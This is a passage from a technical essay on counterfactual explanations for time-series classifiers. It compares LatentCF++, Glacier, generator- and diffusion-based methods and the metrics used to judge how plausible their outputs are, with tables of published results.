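The first bracket is the change made by the search. The second is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is present before the search begins. If the autoencoder turns a peak of 2.5 into one of 2.1, the explanation shows a peak lowered by 0.4, even if the classifier ignores that peak. In the extreme case, the reconstruction already falls in the target class, so LatentCF++ stops immediately and the explanation shows only reconstruction error.

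Adding only the first bracket to the original series would remove the reconstruction error and keep the original's fine detail. But the decoder might not be able to produce the resulting series, and one would have to check it with the classifier again.

Autoencoders also tend to blur fine detail, so a latent-space counterfactual can be smoother than any real recording. In that case, its low roughness partly reflects poor reconstruction.

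### What the LatentCF++ experiments found

On 40 two-class datasets from the UCR archive, LatentCF++ with a convolutional autoencoder changed the class for 99.2% of the series on average. Plain gradient descent on the raw values changed it for less than 20%, as did the original LatentCF with the same kind of autoencoder.

LatentCF also searched a latent space, so the improvement to 99.2% must have come mainly from Adam and the check on p rather than the latent space. The experiments didn't include a search on raw values with Adam, which would have been the natural comparison.

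The quality of the counterfactuals depends heavily on the autoencoder. On the 20 larger datasets, their average L2 distance from the original series was 0.39 with the convolutional autoencoder and 2.54 with the LSTM autoencoder, which processes a series one step at a time. The LSTM autoencoder also had the highest reconstruction error on most datasets. In a published ECG example, its counterfactual strayed from the original at many time steps, while the convolutional one stayed close. The convolutional one also looked slightly smoother than a counterfactual from Karlsson and colleagues' random shapelet forest method, which uses no autoencoder and had an average distance of 0.29.

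The developers measured validity, distance and how far p went past τ, but not plausibility. On average, p exceeded 0.5 by only 0.017, so most counterfactuals lay just across the classifier's decision boundary.

### Glacier's loss and its many versions

Wang, Samsten and colleagues (2024), in *Glacier*, extended LatentCF++ with a penalty on changes to the series. The loss is

L = w · L_pred + (1 − w) · L_prox

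L_pred measures the gap between p and τ. L_prox measures the distance from the original, with a separate weight for every time point. A weight of 1 penalizes changes at that point, and a weight of 0 does not. The main experiments used w = 0.5 and τ = 0.5.

Glacier has four variants, which differ in how they set these weights:

- *Unconstrained* encourages changes anywhere in the series.
- *Uniform* discourages changes equally at all points.
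- *Example-specific* computes weights for each input with a method called LIMESegment.
- *Global* uses one set of weights for all inputs, based on the importance of each interval.

The software library tscf_eval includes a rewrite of Glacier that shows how the example-specific weights work. According to its *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.glacier*, the program first cuts the series into about 11 segments at points where the pattern changes. It then makes 100 altered copies of the series, in which each segment has a 50% chance of being replaced by a simple background signal. A linear regression estimates how much keeping each segment raises the probability of the original class. The quarter of segments with the lowest estimates (three out of 11) get a weight of 0, and the rest get a weight of 1.

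This rule protects the segments that contribute most to the current prediction, although readers would often want to see these changed. It can also encourage noise. If the three free segments in the 100-weight example all lie outside the ten important points, the only way to raise the score there is to add the alternation. Weights based on a poor estimate of importance could accidentally cause the same problem.

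Glacier can search in the latent space of a convolutional or LSTM autoencoder, or directly on the raw values. On raw values with uniform weights, its loss is a class-change term plus a distance, like the Wachter loss, and neither term suppresses oscillations. The version in tscf-eval works only on raw values, and its "unconstrained" variant has no distance penalty. We therefore can't learn much about latent-space search from a result labelled "Glacier" unless we know which version produced it.

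Wang and colleagues tested the combinations on 40 two-class UCR datasets, with 50 test series from each. The classifier was an LSTM-FCN, which combines convolutional and LSTM layers. They compared Glacier with Native Guide and two methods by Karlsson and colleagues. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that Glacier beat all three on proximity and compactness (how few points change), and that its validity was comparable to the best competitor's.

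Later papers used different versions of Glacier. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* used uniform weights because Glacier's developers had found them best. *MASCOTS* (2025), which introduces another counterfactual method, compared that method with the version of Glacier that searches in a convolutional autoencoder's latent space, because that version had given the highest validity.

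### Conflicting re-tests in 2026

The March 2026 test of the soft-DTW method by Kostrzewa and colleagues also included Glacier, on six single-channel datasets. The DTW column again shows distance from the target class, and the last column shows the share of counterfactuals that an Isolation Forest classified as normal.

| Dataset | Validity | L2 | DTW | Accepted as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0.360 | 0.540 | 1.415 | 0.987 |
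| TwoLeadECG | 0.233 | 0.115 | 0.064 | 1.000 |
| GunPoint | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.436 | 1.000 |
| Earthquakes | 0.000 | 0.661 | 1.907 | 1.000 |
| Coffee | 0.455 | 0.795 | 1.024 | 1.000 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 1.000 |

Glacier changed the class for fewer than half of the series on every dataset, and for none on GunPoint and Earthquakes. Its excellent results in the last column are unsurprising, because a real series that has barely changed will pass an outlier test. In the published TwoLeadECG example, Glacier made subtle changes that didn't reproduce the target class's main peak.

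Kostrzewa and colleagues describe Glacier as an autoencoder method but don't state whether they ran it in latent space. I'm doubtful that they did, because its edits on GunPoint were so small. Their average L1 norm was 0.639 over 150 points, or about 0.004 per point, and a latent search would need an autoencoder that reproduces the series about that closely.

 Raw values are a real possibility, then, and the CBF counterfactual, which Kostrzewa and colleagues compare to an adversarial attack, fits that reading.

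*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* also re-tested Glacier, clearly using the version that searches an autoencoder's latent space, on 13 UCR datasets. Validity was high on some datasets and zero on others. Scores from three outlier detectors were just as unstable, with the Local Outlier Factor reaching its maximum of 1.0 and the one-class SVM ranging from 0 to 1. On GunPoint, the plotted counterfactuals had abrupt local distortions and irregular fluctuations, which a latent search should suppress. The paper's own method, a trained generator, also decodes its results from a latent space but had much steadier scores, so using a decoder doesn't always lead to such failures.

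Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues got the opposite result in *ConceptCF* (July 2026). They gave Glacier an autoencoder, turned off early stopping, and reached 100% validity on all five of their datasets, including CBF, GunPoint and Coffee, where Kostrzewa and colleagues had found validity of 36%, 0% and 45.5%. The table gives the average probability of the new class and the root-mean-square change per point, on data scaled to an overall standard deviation of 1.

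| Dataset | Probability, Glacier | Change, Glacier | Change, Native Guide | Change, Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense | 0.992 | 0.934 | 0.540 | 0.766 |
| CBF | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.567 | 0.231 |
| Coffee | 0.970 | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.018 |
| ECG200 | 0.986 | 0.516 | 0.297 | 0.068 |
| GunPoint | 0.987 | 0.309 | 0.222 | 0.044 |

Glacier made larger edits than Native Guide on every dataset, and on GunPoint its edits were seven times as large as the Wachter search's. It also changed every time point, which seems to contradict the good compactness reported in 2024. The rule for counting changed points may explain part of the discrepancy, since a decoder almost never returns exactly the original value.

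Glacier ranked first for plausibility in this test, but the measure was biased toward it. Jutte and colleagues scored plausibility by how much an autoencoder's reconstruction error rose after the edit, and they used the same autoencoder whose latent space Glacier searched. An autoencoder usually reproduces its own decoder's outputs well, even if they don't resemble real series.

In the IMFACT experiments, Glacier succeeded on FaultDetectionA but failed on FruitFlies, where about 80% of its values fell outside the range observed for the target class. Schlegel and colleagues describe Glacier as a latent-space search, but they ran it from the same software library to which Jutte and colleagues had to add autoencoders, so it is unclear whether Glacier used an autoencoder in these experiments.

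### Searches that stop short and searches that go astray

There are two kinds of failure, which probably have different causes. In the March re-test, the edits were mostly small and the results looked normal, but the class didn't change. On FruitFlies, and on some of the 13 datasets in the policy-learning re-test, the results didn't look like real data.

The loss itself can make a search stop before it crosses the decision boundary. Suppose L_pred is (p − τ)², as in LatentCF++. Its slope shrinks to zero as p approaches τ, while the distance penalty still pulls the series back toward the original. The minimum of the combined loss therefore lies on the wrong side of the boundary whenever there is a distance penalty.

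For example, suppose p rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 as the search completes an edit that averages 0.1 per point. With w = 0.5 and an L1 penalty averaged over the points, the loss is lowest when the edit is 69% complete and p is 0.375. If the required edit averaged 0.32 per point or more, the loss would be lowest with no edit at all. Adam may still overshoot the minimum and cross the boundary by chance. The probabilities above 0.9 in Jutte and colleagues' test suggest that their version used a target well above 0.5, which would explain both its perfect validity and its large edits.

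A new classifier also upsets the balance between the two terms. For two classes, the slope of p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1 but only 0.001 at p = 0.001. The more confident the classifier is in its original prediction, the weaker the class-change term becomes relative to the distance penalty. tscf-eval has a setting that softens overconfident probabilities, and its recommended value of w is at least 0.75 for classifiers other than neural networks. Kostrzewa and colleagues used the recommended settings with a new convolutional classifier, which was 100% accurate on four of the six datasets. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because Glacier also failed completely on Earthquakes, where accuracy was only 78%.

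Step size also matters. Wang and colleagues published an example command that sets Adam's learning rate to 0.0001. Adam moves each number by roughly that amount per step, so a raw value needs about 1,000 steps to move by 0.1. For data with a standard deviation of 1, the default learning rate in tscf_eval is 100 times larger. The LatentCF++ developers tried several learning rates and reported the one with the best validity, an advantage that a re-test with fixed settings doesn't have.

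The number of classes seems less important. In the March re-test, Glacier did better on CBF, which has three classes, than on GunPoint, which has two. However, the *Glacier* page of Extremum, the research project behind the method, describes it as particularly suited to two-class problems.

None of this explains values outside the normal range. A search that stops short stays near a real series, so the FruitFlies result points to a poor reconstruction, a latent vector far from the training data, or a search on raw values that went too far. Poor reconstruction is a particular risk with small datasets. Training good networks for LatentCF++ was difficult with fewer than 500 series, and Coffee has only 56 in total.

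Reconstruction error would be easy to check by running the autoencoder without any search and measuring D(E(x)) in the same way as the counterfactuals. If these reconstructions already fall outside the normal range, the autoencoder is the cause; otherwise, the search must be. The published re-tests of Glacier don't report this comparison.

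## What do trained generators add?

A plain autoencoder can also decode unrealistic series, such as the heartbeat with a bump 6.3 high, and its training doesn't mark them as unlikely. Researchers train generators to produce new series that follow the distribution of the real ones, often separately for each class. A counterfactual search can use these generators to favor likely edits.

In published tests, counterfactuals from trained generators often resemble the target class better than those from simpler methods. But they also tend to change more of the original series, and they can fail badly when the target class has few training examples.

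### Learning which series are likely

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds this knowledge to an ordinary autoencoder. Its encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent number instead of a single value, and the decoder uses a random draw from that distribution. An extra loss term keeps these draws close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Latent vectors far from the origin then represent unusual series, and a search can avoid them by adding ½(z₁² + z₂² + …) to its loss.

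Suppose one latent number, z, controls the height of a bump, and bump heights in real series have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A bump of height 0.63 corresponds to z = 1.26 and adds 0.8 to the loss, while a bump ten times as high, at 6.3, corresponds to z = 12.6 and adds 79.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns the distribution without computing such a penalty. It trains one network, the generator, to produce series and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. Training the generator reduces the differences the discriminator can detect, such as jitter that real heartbeats lack.

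Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a GAN to edit heartbeats. Its generator takes a beat, the predicted class and the target class, and outputs the edit. The loss penalizes the L1 size of the edit and any failure to change the class. The discriminator compares edited beats with real beats of the target class and scores every time step, so it can penalize an artifact at a single point. Another term requires the generator to turn each counterfactual back into the original, which discourages changes unrelated to the class.

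The table compares the GAN with CFProto, a search guided by a typical example of each class. It shows the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between each method's counterfactuals and real test beats, first all together and then within each predicted class. MMD² is 0 when two sets of series have the same distribution.

| Method | MMD², all beats | MMD², normal | MMD², abnormal | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
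| CFProto | 0.027 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| GAN | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

CFProto scores better in the first column, but its edited beats stayed among the beats of their original class and often resembled adversarial attacks. The first column doesn't measure this, because unedited copies of the test beats would score a perfect 0. A model of heartbeats in general has the same weakness, since a realistic beat of the wrong class is still likely. The GAN's edits were 27% larger but brought the beats much closer to the class that the classifier now predicted.

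### Time-CF: generated stretches at shapelet positions

Time-CF, from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification*, combines a generator with copying:

1. Sample candidate shapelets from the training series and keep those that best separate the classes.
2. Train TimeGAN, a GAN designed for time series, on all training series outside the input's class.
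3. Generate a set of complete artificial series.
4. For each shapelet from the input's class, cut the same time interval out of every artificial series and paste it into the input.
5. Keep the results that change the class, and recommend the one with the fewest changed points.

TimeGAN can supply many more donors than the few nearest neighbors that Native Guide uses. But it generates them without using the input, so a stretch taken from one may not fit the values on either side, and the joins can be as abrupt as before. With so many candidates, the program could pick one that meets the original smoothly at both ends, but the rule in step 5 doesn't take the joins into account.

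Huang and colleagues tested Time-CF on four UCR datasets with four kinds of classifier. Averaged over the classifiers, it found a counterfactual in 96% of attempts on FordA, 92% on MoteStrain and 88% on ECG200, but only 17% on Wafer, which contains sensor readings from chip manufacturing. Its success rates for individual classifiers are all multiples of one sixth, so each may come from only six attempts. Native Guide succeeded in only 30% to 70% of attempts and changed nearly every point, so the comparison probably used the version of Native Guide that averages two series.

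An earlier version appears in Chen's (2023) master's thesis, *A Dual-Technique Approach*. Chen trained TimeGAN only on the relevant stretches of target-class series, then explained two series per dataset, one from each class, and repeated each test with up to three random seeds. The table shows the share of ECG200 counterfactuals that an Isolation Forest flagged as outliers.

| Classifier | Normal to infarction (31 training beats in the target class) | Infarction to normal (69 training beats in the target class) |
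|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 81% | 30% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 34% |
| Interval forest (DrCIF) | 44% | 0% |
| Random forest on 22 features (Catch22) | 53% | 40% |

The results were worse in every row when TimeGAN had only 31 beats to learn from. But each column covers a single beat, and the one in the first column may have been unusual. On FordA, which has 3,601 training series, the Isolation Forest flagged none of the counterfactuals. This is consistent with generators doing better when they have more training data, but most of the edits there changed less than a fifth of the series, which may barely affect a detector's score.

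The failures on Wafer may come from how step 1 picks positions rather than from the generator. Only 97 of its 1,000 training series are abnormal, and Chen points out that information gain, the score used to rank shapelets, works poorly on such imbalanced data. If step 1 picks the wrong positions, even perfect stretches from TimeGAN will not change the class.

### GenFacts: starting inside the target class

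*GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a VAE for series with several channels. Its training loss includes two extra terms that make the latent space more useful for counterfactuals. The first penalizes differences between the classifier's probabilities for a series and for its reconstruction, so that reconstruction alone is less likely to change the predicted class. The second, a contrastive loss, moves latent vectors of the same class together and those of different classes apart.

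The search begins at the average latent vector of the input's k nearest neighbors in the target class, which Seifi and colleagues call a prototype. Gradient descent then minimizes

L = −log p + 0.5 · ‖D(z) − x‖² + 0.001 · ‖z‖²

where p is the probability of the target class, x the original series and D(z) the decoded counterfactual. LatentCF++ starts at the original and stops just across the decision boundary. GenFacts starts well inside the target class and moves back toward the original. Seifi and colleagues first tried starting from the original with a pull toward the prototype, but starting at the prototype succeeded more often and needed fewer steps.

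The last term is the realism constraint, which penalizes distance from the origin of the latent space. It is the same for every target class, so resemblance to a particular class has to come from the starting point and the classifier. The constraint is also weak. The latent space has 40 dimensions, so a typical draw has a squared length of about 40, which adds only 0.04 to the loss.

The main test used radar recordings of five hand gestures, such as a push or a left swipe. A counterfactual counted as plausible if a group of Isolation Forests accepted it and its distance from the training data was within the normal range. Distances here are L1 distances between summary statistics of the series, so they aren't comparable with the L1 values above.

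| Method | Distance | Validity | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 63.4 | 100% | 68.8% |
| TSEvo | 50.6 | 100% | 3.1% |
| CFProto | 1.8 | 52.5% | 0% |
| SPARCE | 450.6 | 94.5% | 0% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 28.8 | 100% | 71.9% |
| GenFacts | 97.5 | 100% | 87.5% |

GenFacts had the highest plausibility, and five human evaluators also rated its results the most interpretable. The 18.7% gain the paper reports is its lead over CoMTE in percentage points. Multi-SpaCE scored slightly higher than CoMTE, so GenFacts led its best competitor by 15.6 points. Multi-SpaCE's edits were also less than a third as large. All the plausibility scores match multiples of 1/32, so the test may have covered only 32 counterfactuals. If so, GenFacts's lead over Multi-SpaCE amounts to five of them.

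The earlier method SPARCE also uses a GAN, but its edits were by far the largest and none passed the plausibility test. Evidently, training a generator is not enough by itself to make edits small and plausible.

Seifi and colleagues also removed parts of the GenFacts loss one at a time. Without the class-change term, 81.3% of the counterfactuals still had the target class, presumably because the search started in that class. Without the realism constraint, plausibility fell to 68.8%, the same as CoMTE's, which is a surprisingly large effect for such a weak term. The plausibility score depends on summary statistics such as averages and correlations, which a short burst of jitter might hardly change.

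### CELT: clusters of desired series and local edits

A VAE's decoder usually changes every time point, even if only one part of the series matters. CELT, the method by Yamaguchi and colleagues, edits only a few short segments, guided by clusters of desired-class series in its latent space. Using several clusters should help when a class has several typical shapes, because the search can aim for one shape instead of an average of them.

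CELT also works with one-class models, which learn only what normal series look like and flag everything else. Native Guide needs a recorded example from another class, and Time-CF needs a set of them. When a one-class model monitors a machine, the desired class is normal operation, so the counterfactual shows what would have to change for an alarm to disappear. There are usually plenty of normal recordings to learn from, even if the fault has occurred only once.

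Yamaguchi and colleagues report that CELT works on UCR datasets. Its local edits should be easier to read than GenFacts's, but each edited segment again has two ends where new values meet old ones. Whether the edits look natural depends on how well the decoder handles those joins.

### A network that proposes the edit in one pass

GenFacts and CELT still solve a new problem for every input. The method in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, by Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, learns from many training series how to output a counterfactual directly. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards:

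1. A trained autoencoder turns a training series into 8 to 64 latent numbers, depending on the dataset.
2. A network called the actor takes this latent vector, the predicted class and the target class, and outputs a new latent vector.
3. The program adds some random noise to the new vector, decodes it and runs the classifier.
4. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the classifier predicts the target class and 0 otherwise.
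5. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward. The actor then learns to output vectors for which the critic predicts a high reward and the decoded series stays close to the original.

Training takes 50,000 such steps. Afterward, the program only has to run the encoder, actor and decoder once for each series.

The actor follows the gradient of the critic, which has learned from many series and works on a short latent vector. Because the method doesn't use the classifier's gradient, it should avoid one source of jagged edits, and it can explain classifiers that have no gradient, such as decision trees.

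However, nothing in the loss directly rewards realism. The autoencoder is plain, and the reward depends only on the predicted class. Any realism comes from training the decoder on real series and keeping the actor's outputs within a limited range.

Another experiment suggests that training details also matter. The program normally stores past attempts and reuses them in later updates. When Li and colleagues turned this off, most counterfactuals still changed the class, but their outlier scores rose and varied much more.

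On 13 UCR datasets, the method's mean validity was 0.95. Its Isolation Forest score averaged about 0.15 and was at most 0.35 on any dataset, while the competing methods' scores ranged from 0 to 1. Its Local Outlier Factor and one-class SVM scores were close to 0. Its L1 and L2 distances were larger than those of TimeX, Info-CELS and the Wachter search, but its L∞ distance was similar to those of TimeX and Info-CELS. Its edits were therefore spread over much of the series instead of forming tall spikes.

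TimeX often changed the predicted class of nearly every series in this test, but in the thesis by Sanz Rodríguez it did so for at most 21% of the series in any dataset. TimeX's two developers co-wrote the new paper, so they may have used better settings.

On GunPoint, the plotted counterfactuals kept the rise and fall of the hand movement better than those from other methods did. They still had small irregular distortions, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the autoencoder.

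The time savings depend on how many explanations are needed. If training takes half an hour and an ordinary search takes ten seconds per series, training saves time after 180 series. In the experiments, the new method had the lowest total time on large datasets such as FordA and Wafer, while the older methods could be faster on small ones such as Coffee. Each new classifier also requires training a new actor, because the rewards come from the classifier.

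### Diffusion: adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to predict clean series from real ones with different amounts of random noise added. It can then turn pure noise into a realistic series by removing the noise step by step. To make a counterfactual, the program adds only enough noise to blur the original, then pushes the series toward the target class while removing the noise.

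*DreaMR* (Bedel and Çukur, 2023) applied this to functional MRI, which records activity in many brain regions over time. Its classifiers predicted a person's gender or which of seven tasks the person was doing. Ordinary diffusion would need hundreds of steps per counterfactual. *DreaMR* divided the 1,024 noise levels into four ranges, with a separate network for each, then repeatedly trained new networks to do in one step what had taken two. After seven rounds, eight steps covered all 1,024 levels.

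At the end of each range, DreaMR estimates the clean series, computes the classifier's gradient at that estimate and adds a multiple of the gradient to the noisy series. It uses the clean estimate because the classifier was not trained on noisy data. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced DiME, a similar method for images, found that this worked better than applying the classifier to noisy inputs.

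Later denoising steps can remove jitter that the gradient adds, since jitter looks like noise. But the published algorithm applies the last gradient in the final step, with no denoising after it, so some of the classifier's raw gradient may remain in the counterfactual.

The table shows results for gender classifiers on 1,093 recordings of people at rest. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far the counterfactuals' distribution is from that of the original recordings. For the accuracy column, Bedel and Çukur trained a simple classifier on the counterfactuals and tested it on real recordings.

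| Method | Type of model | Distance | FID | Accuracy | Seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreaMR | Diffusion | 38.4 | 22.4 | 74.0% | 2.7 |
| DiME | Diffusion | 65.2 | 37.5 | 67.6% | 22.1 |
| CAG | GAN | 120.6 | 27.3 | 49.1% | 0.1 |
| CheXplain | GAN | 128.2 | 114.6 | 66.4% | 0.4 |
| DiVE | VAE | 112.6 | 97.9 | 73.6% | 1.8 |
| LatentShift | Autoencoder | 45.3 | 34.9 | 69.1% | 1.0 |

DreaMR made the smallest edits, had the best FID, and was eight times as fast as DiME. The other methods don't rank neatly by model type. LatentShift, which uses an autoencoder, beat the VAE and one of the GANs on both distance and FID. On the seven-task data, though, it had the worst FID of all six methods.

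CAG had the second-best FID, but the classifier trained on its counterfactuals did no better than guessing. The counterfactuals looked fairly realistic but contained almost no usable information about the difference between the classes. CFProto's heartbeats had the same problem, which FID can't detect because it compares the counterfactuals with the originals.

DreaMR's diffusion model is not specific to any class, so it can be used with several classifiers without retraining. But only the classifier's gradient moves a recording toward the target class. The comparison also didn't include validity, which is how often each method changed the prediction.

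Another tradeoff is that adding less noise preserves more of the original series but makes the class harder to change. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves a heartbeat's main spike of 2.5 easy to recognize but hides a ripple of 0.1. The model then replaces that ripple with one typical of real heartbeats, and this change appears in the edit even if it has no effect on the classifier's output.

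Normalizing flows avoid this loss because they can convert a series into a latent vector and back without error. *CeFlow* (2023) uses them to make counterfactuals for tabular data and credits exact conversion for part of its good performance. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use flow matching, a related technique, for images. Little or no published work seems to apply flows to counterfactuals for time-series classifiers.

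Some papers on "counterfactual" time series deal with a different task. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of estimating what the light traffic near a school on a hot summer holiday would have been if the same holiday had been cool. The model infers the hidden circumstances, such as the holiday, changes the temperature and generates new traffic data. *DoFlow* (2025) uses flows for similar questions.

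Both models estimate what would have happened in the world under different conditions, rather than explaining a classifier. Nobody can observe what the traffic would have been on a cooler day, so Xia and colleagues measured the accuracy of their counterfactuals on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. With a classifier, anyone can check a counterfactual's validity by running the classifier on it.

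### Small training sets, repeated outputs and lost detail

Generators need more data than most UCR datasets offer. Van Looveren and colleagues trained their GAN on 4,500 heartbeats and merged four abnormal classes into one, so it didn't have to learn the rarest classes separately. The policy-learning method's datasets include Chinatown, with 20 training series, and TwoLeadECG, with 23. An autoencoder can nearly memorize so few series, so the decoded counterfactuals may be close copies of them. Outlier detectors would still give these copies good scores, because they were trained on the same series.

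GANs can also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. In the extreme case, a generator could return the same summer day as the counterfactual for every winter day in ItalyPowerDemand. Validity and outlier scores would be perfect, but the explanation would contain no information about the individual input. Xia and colleagues cite mode collapse and unstable training as reasons diffusion models have become more common for time series.

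A distance penalty works against this, and so does Van Looveren and colleagues' requirement that the generator recover the original from the counterfactual. A simple check would be to measure whether the counterfactuals differ from one another as much as real series of the target class do. The tests of GenFacts and the policy-learning method don't include this comparison.

VAEs, like plain autoencoders, tend to blur detail. If a spike falls at point 3 or point 4 equally often and the latent vector doesn't record which, the decoder minimizes squared reconstruction error by drawing a half-height spike at both points. A discriminator could easily learn to reject that shape, so a GAN is less likely to produce it. Methods that replace only a short stretch of the series, such as Time-CF, keep the original detail everywhere else.

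## How is plausibility measured in numbers?

Researchers usually measure plausibility with an outlier detector or the distance to real series. Every such measure misses some artifacts, and several give excellent scores to edits that don't change the class. A fair test therefore has to use more than one measure and compare each result with the scores of real series.

### Two edits of the same size

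Two different edits to a series of 100 points can have nearly the same L2 norm. A zigzag edit alternately adds and subtracts 0.2 along the whole series. A bump edit adds 0.632 to ten adjacent points and leaves the other 90 unchanged. Both norms are about 2, because 100 × 0.2² = 4 and 10 × 0.632² ≈ 4.

| Measure of the edit | Zigzag | Bump |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 20 | 6.32 |
| L2 | 2 | 2 |
| L∞ | 0.2 | 0.632 |
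| DTW cost, if the original is flat | 4 | 4 |
| Points changed | 100 | 10 |
| Summed squared successive differences | 15.84 | 0.8 |
| Energy in waves of fewer than ten cycles | 0% | 91% |

The zigzag scores better under L∞, so L∞ catches spikes but not oscillation. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification* (Kan, Rezaei and Liu, 2024) treats a high L∞ as a sign of abrupt change. This works in its GunPoint example, where a gradient-based counterfactual has a jagged falling edge that is small under L1 and L2 but large under L∞. But L∞ measures the largest change at any one time step, not how abruptly the series changes. Shifting a whole series up by 1 gives an L∞ of 1 without adding any jumps.

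DTW can't separate the two edits on a flat original either, because it then gives the same result as the squared L2 distance.

The sum of squared differences between neighboring points clearly separates the zigzag from the bump. The zigzag has 99 steps of 0.4, which give a sum of about 15.8, while the bump has two steps of 0.632, which give about 0.8. The sum detects bad joins less well. A peak with the values 0, 1, 2.5, 1, 0 already contributes 6.5, and making it 10% taller adds about 1.4. Two joins with jumps of 0.7 and 0.9 add about 1.3, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between heartbeats. Comparing each step with the steps at the same point in real beats is a better way to find joins.

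A counterfactual with a low sum can still be implausible. Kan and colleagues point out that real series in the Earthquakes dataset consist of isolated peaks and zeros, so a smooth counterfactual would look wrong there.

### What outlier detectors respond to

Plausibility can be measured as the share of counterfactuals that an outlier detector classifies as normal. The usual detectors are still Isolation Forest, Local Outlier Factor (LOF) and one-class SVM, as in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*.

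**Isolation Forest** builds many random trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the training series by whether their value at a random time point is above or below a random cutoff. An unusual series is usually alone after a few splits, so a short average path across the trees marks an outlier.

When trained on 100 heartbeats, the Isolation Forest in scikit-learn, a Python library, stops each path through a tree after at most seven splits. Each of its 100 trees therefore checks at most seven of a heartbeat's 96 values. On average, no more than about seven trees check any given value, so a spike at one point barely changes the average path length. The trees never compare neighboring values directly, so a zigzag usually passes as normal if each value stays within its normal range. This may be why Isolation Forest hardly distinguished Native Guide's heartbeats from the spikier Wachter-style ones when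 Delaney and colleagues tested both. It should do better with series that leave the normal range over a long stretch.

**LOF** compares a series' distance to its nearest neighbors with those neighbors' distances to their own neighbors. A ratio near 1 is normal, and scikit-learn flags ratios above 1.5 by default. Suppose real series are about 5 apart in L2 distance. Adding the zigzag to a new series increases its distance to them from 5 to √(25 + 4) ≈ 5.4, a ratio of only 1.08. LOF wouldn't flag the zigzag until it reached about ±0.56. If real series were only 1 apart, the original zigzag would give a ratio of 2.2. LOF therefore misses more noise when the training series are few and far apart, which is common in the UCR archive.

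**One-class SVM** draws a boundary around the region where most training series lie. With the usual settings it also depends on L2 distance, so it has the same trouble telling a zigzag from a bump. The parameter ν limits the share of training series that may fall outside the boundary. The default in scikit-learn is 0.5, which typically leaves about half of them outside. A score of 50% could then mean that the counterfactuals are as normal as real data.

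A one-class SVM can also work on the matrix profile, where a spike or a bad join shows up as windows with no close match, even if the rest of the series is ordinary. This method detects irregular jitter more easily than a regular zigzag, which can go undetected because it looks the same in every window, so the windows still match each other.

Researchers should test any detector they use on real series that were not in its training data. If it accepts 80% of those, a 78% acceptance rate for counterfactuals is excellent.

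A detector trained on all classes together also doesn't measure whether a counterfactual resembles the target class. Training it on that class alone would fix this, but ECG5000's smallest class has only two training series.

### Distance to the target class

Kostrzewa and colleagues report the average DTW distance from a counterfactual to the ten nearest target-class series. This distance is sensitive to the overall shape of the curve, so it will be large if the target class has a tall peak and the counterfactual has none.

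The raw values are hard to compare across datasets. The soft-DTW method scored 0.015 on ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have 24 values, and 3.445 on Epilepsy, whose series have 206 time points in three channels. Dividing each score by the same distance computed for real target-class series would make the scores easier to interpret.

It would also show when a counterfactual is too close. If ten real series share one shape and differ only by independent noise with variance s² at each point, the average squared distance per point is 2s² between any two of them but only about s² between each one and the shared shape. An average with unnaturally little noise would therefore score better on this measure than every real series, so the best value is the one real series get rather than the lowest possible.

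Kan and colleagues redesigned the measure for their benchmark. They doubted that distances between raw values represent the data distribution well, and they considered autoencoders too hard to train on small datasets. Instead they describe each series by its representation in the last layer of the classifier. For a counterfactual r and a class c, they calculate

Dist_class = (average squared distance from r to its 5 nearest training series in c) / (average of the same quantity over the training series in c)

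Dist_all is the same ratio computed over the whole training set. A value near 1 means the counterfactual is about as close to its neighbors as a real series is.

In the GunPoint example, the counterfactual with the jagged falling edge had large latent distances, although it was close to the original. No training series has such an edge. Another method, TSEvo, produced a counterfactual with a small bump on the falling edge and an abrupt change near point 110, as if the actor had jerked a hand away and immediately returned it. This counterfactual also had large latent distances.

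This measure's weakness is that its representation comes from the classifier under study. An artifact that the classifier ignores may not affect the plausibility score. There is also a risk in the other direction, since a gradient search changes exactly the features the classifier uses. In the 100-weight linear classifier, the only quantity comparable to a last layer is the classifier's output score. The jagged edit and the flat bump both raise it by 1.9, so they would look equally plausible. A deep network keeps more information about each series, but how much depends on the network. Kan and colleagues suspect that this is why SETS, which inserts shapelets, did poorly on plausibility with one classifier and relatively well with two others.

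They found similar patterns for Dist_all and Dist_class and recommend Dist_all if there is room for only one. I would choose Dist_class, because an unedited series gets a good Dist_all just by being close to the training data as a whole. In a layer that separates the classes, the same series should be far from the target class and so get a poor Dist_class.

### Reconstruction error, autocorrelation and frequency

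An autoencoder trained on real series can also detect implausible counterfactuals. The score is the average squared difference between the counterfactual and its reconstruction. If the decoder can't produce a fast alternation, the zigzag adds 0.2² = 0.04 per point to the error. Where the normal error is 0.01, this raises it to 0.05, five times the normal level. The bump adds almost nothing if the decoder can produce bumps.

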